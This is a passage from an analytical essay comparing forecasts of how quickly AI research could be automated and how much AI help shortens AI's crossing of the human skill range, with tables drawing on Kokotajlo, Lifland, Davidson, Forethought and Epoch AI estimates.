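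The update also includes a simple forecast of when AI will fully automate coding. It extrapolates the gain, defined as the coding speed-up minus 1, because a speed-up of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a 2x speed-up now, a gain that doubles every 5 months, and a 20x speed-up at full automation. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction for Claude Mythos Preview, imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would shorten the wait to about 15 months. The forecast ends at full coding automation, which is roughly where the *AI 2027* gap begins.

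Kokotajlo and his colleagues also compared *AI 2027* with later events, and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The speed-up from AI was furthest behind the scenario, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

### After AI can do all of the research

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts at roughly the point where AI finishes crossing the human range. It assumes that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and estimates how much progress would occur in a year with compute held fixed.

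Davidson and Houlden's simulation draws the initial speed-up of software progress from a range of 2x to 32x, with a median of 8x. Separate methods of estimating the speed-up gave 10x, 15x, 21x and 28x. They chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to research, which in their version must exceed 1 after an allowance for fixed compute. They start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it in five steps:

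| Adjustment | Returns after it |
|---|---|
| Better training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger scales of hardware with easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance of a value above 1. Each step is a rough judgement, and leaving out any one of the last three steps would put the median well above 1.

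Davidson and Houlden guess that training such an AI would take 2 to 6 orders of magnitude more compute than a human lifetime of learning, and they think learning could become another 4 to 10 orders more efficient than the brain's. That leaves 6 to 16 orders of room for efficiency gains, so limits on efficiency would not restrict a crossing of 2 orders.

One published forecast gives about a 60% chance that software alone compresses at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance for ten years. It attributes about half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. At the median speed-up of 8x, that takes nine months even if the pace stays constant.

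The initial speed-up explains almost all of the one-year result. If the pace stayed constant after the initial jump, fitting three years of progress into one would need a speed-up of at least 6x, and fitting in ten years would need at least 20x. In Forethought's distribution, the chances of those speed-ups are 60% and 17%. The full simulation, which includes feedback, gives 57% and 18% for the same amounts of progress. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. The chance of three years' progress in four months is 21% at a constant pace and 41% in the simulation.

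The pace of progress changes slowly in most runs. With returns of 2.5, software has to double more than five times before the pace doubles. In other runs, returns are below 1 and progress slows, which roughly cancels the gains over a full year.

The 16-fold range for the initial speed-up would change the crossing time only about twofold. In the running example, if the progress multiplier rose geometrically from 1 to 2, 8 or 32, the crossing would take 18, 12.5 or 9 months. These times are illustrative and don't account for ideas getting harder to find.

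Forethought also ran a version of the simulation in which AI help builds up gradually before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, probably because this version uses higher returns and more distant limits. But Forethought set the build-up to five years, so the simulation can't predict how long AI takes to cross the human range.

### Why some forecasters expect less

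Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, as Forethought summarises their view. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who disagree with them, set out three of their arguments:

- The returns to research are probably below or near 1 after accounting for experiment compute and data. If they start above 1, they soon fall below it.
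- AI research takes a broad set of abilities, so AI may automate it only after much other work.
- Research explains only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity. Most of the rest comes from giving workers more equipment, so AI's value will come mainly from wide use across the economy.

A limit of one order of magnitude would hardly affect the running example, because training compute supplies one of the two orders during the 18.5-month crossing and algorithms supply the other. The limit would matter if training compute stopped growing, since algorithms would then have to supply both. Low returns also change little, as long as staff and experiment compute keep growing fast enough to sustain the old rate. Someone can therefore agree with Erdil and Barnett about the explosion and still expect AI help to shorten the crossing.

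A bigger challenge is that AI may not be able to do most research tasks until it can do most other jobs. The effort multiplier would then stay low for much of the human range, and the constant-rate estimate would be nearly right. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that companies have the strongest incentive to automate AI research first, have plenty of data on it, and need only cognitive skills to do it. The spread of AI-written code at Anthropic since then supports their view on coding. It is weaker evidence on choosing experiments, where AI still lost most comparisons with researchers who had chosen well.

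The argument about productivity concerns AI's value to the whole economy. AI could greatly speed up its own development while research remained a small source of economic growth, so this argument has little bearing on how long AI takes to cross the human range in AI research.

The AI Futures Project and Epoch AI also disagree about how far software efficiency can improve. Epoch AI's GATE model of AI and the economy caps it at 10,000 times today's level by default, while Davidson's 2023 model caps it at a trillion times. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the lower cap far too low. Even that cap allows 4 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, compared with 1 in the running example.

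Forecasters without a detailed model have also been cautious. In a pilot study that METR published in 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8%. Both groups answered before the staff polls and code counts of 2026.

The claim that progress will accelerate threefold is much stronger than the claim that AI help shortens the crossing. If training compute kept growing 4.5x a year, algorithmic progress would have to run 5.7 times as fast as before to triple the growth of effective compute. In the running example, effective compute at the top of the range grows only 1.3 times as fast as at the start. A superforecaster who gives a tripling an 8% probability could therefore accept the whole running example.

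The experts' 20% is also compatible with Forethought's 60%, because Forethought assumes that AI has already automated the research. If experts thought there was a one-in-three chance of that by 2029, and a 60% chance that it would then triple the pace, they would estimate 20%.

### What the different gaps do to the comparison

The next table compares the forecasts with the running example. For Forethought, the gap is the first three years' worth of progress after full automation, and the time with AI help is calculated from the median speed-up, assuming a constant pace.

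| Forecast | Gap | Speed-up from AI at the start | Time without AI help | Time with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Weak to best AI researcher | None | 21 months | 18.5 months |
| Davidson, best guess | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 1.25x to 2x | 12 years | 5 years |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Best coder to best researcher | 5x | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Forethought | Three years of progress after full automation | 8x | 3 years | 9 months |

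The later a gap begins, the more AI help the forecast includes from the start. Applying Kokotajlo and Lifland's 13-fold reduction to the whole human range would assume that weak AI helps as much as strong AI. It would cut the 21 months to less than two, which is shorter than a single training run.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 4-year baseline also assumes no growth in training compute, but Forethought's 3-year baseline includes it. If compute growth supplied half of progress, as both teams assume, progress at the recent pace would close the 4-year gap in about 2 years, and AI help would shorten that time about 7-fold instead of 13-fold.

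Davidson's gap probably contains most of the human range in AI research, but it also contains jobs unrelated to research. The gap is twice as wide as the range in the running example, so AI has more time to speed up progress. Davidson's factor of 2.4 also includes faster progress on chips and faster economic growth, which matter little in a short crossing.

### Values that make the effect small, moderate or large

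The last table uses the running example's method to calculate the crossing for three sets of values. In every column, training compute grows 4.5x a year, staff and experiment compute together grow 3x, and the effort multiplier rises geometrically from 1. Researchers use AI one generation behind the frontier.

A multiplier of 2 at the top is about what Anthropic's staff poll implies for today. A multiplier of 40 is roughly what Forethought's 30 copies at 30 times human speed would give. They would supply 900 times as much research labour, and raising 900 to the power of 0.55 to allow for fixed experiment compute gives 42. The 10x growth in algorithmic efficiency is Anson Ho's guess, which implies returns of 2.1.

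The effort multiplier has the largest effect. Lowering it from 10 to 2 in the moderate column, with everything else unchanged, lengthens the crossing from 16.9 months to 19.8. Halving λ to 0.5, with r still at 1, lengthens it to 18.4 months, and doubling the generation time lengthens it to 18.2. The loop gain is below 1 in all three columns, so none of them involves self-sustaining acceleration. All figures are illustrative.

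| | Small effect | Moderate effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the human range (orders of magnitude) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Effort multiplier at the top (M) | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Immediate response of progress to effort (λ) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency at the start | 3x | 3x | 10x |
| Returns to research (r) | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Generation time | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
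| Loop gain (G) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Constant-rate estimate | 10.6 months | 21.2 months | 29.0 months |
| Crossing with AI help | 10.5 months | 16.9 months | 18.5 months |
| Time saved by AI help | 1% | 20% | 36% |
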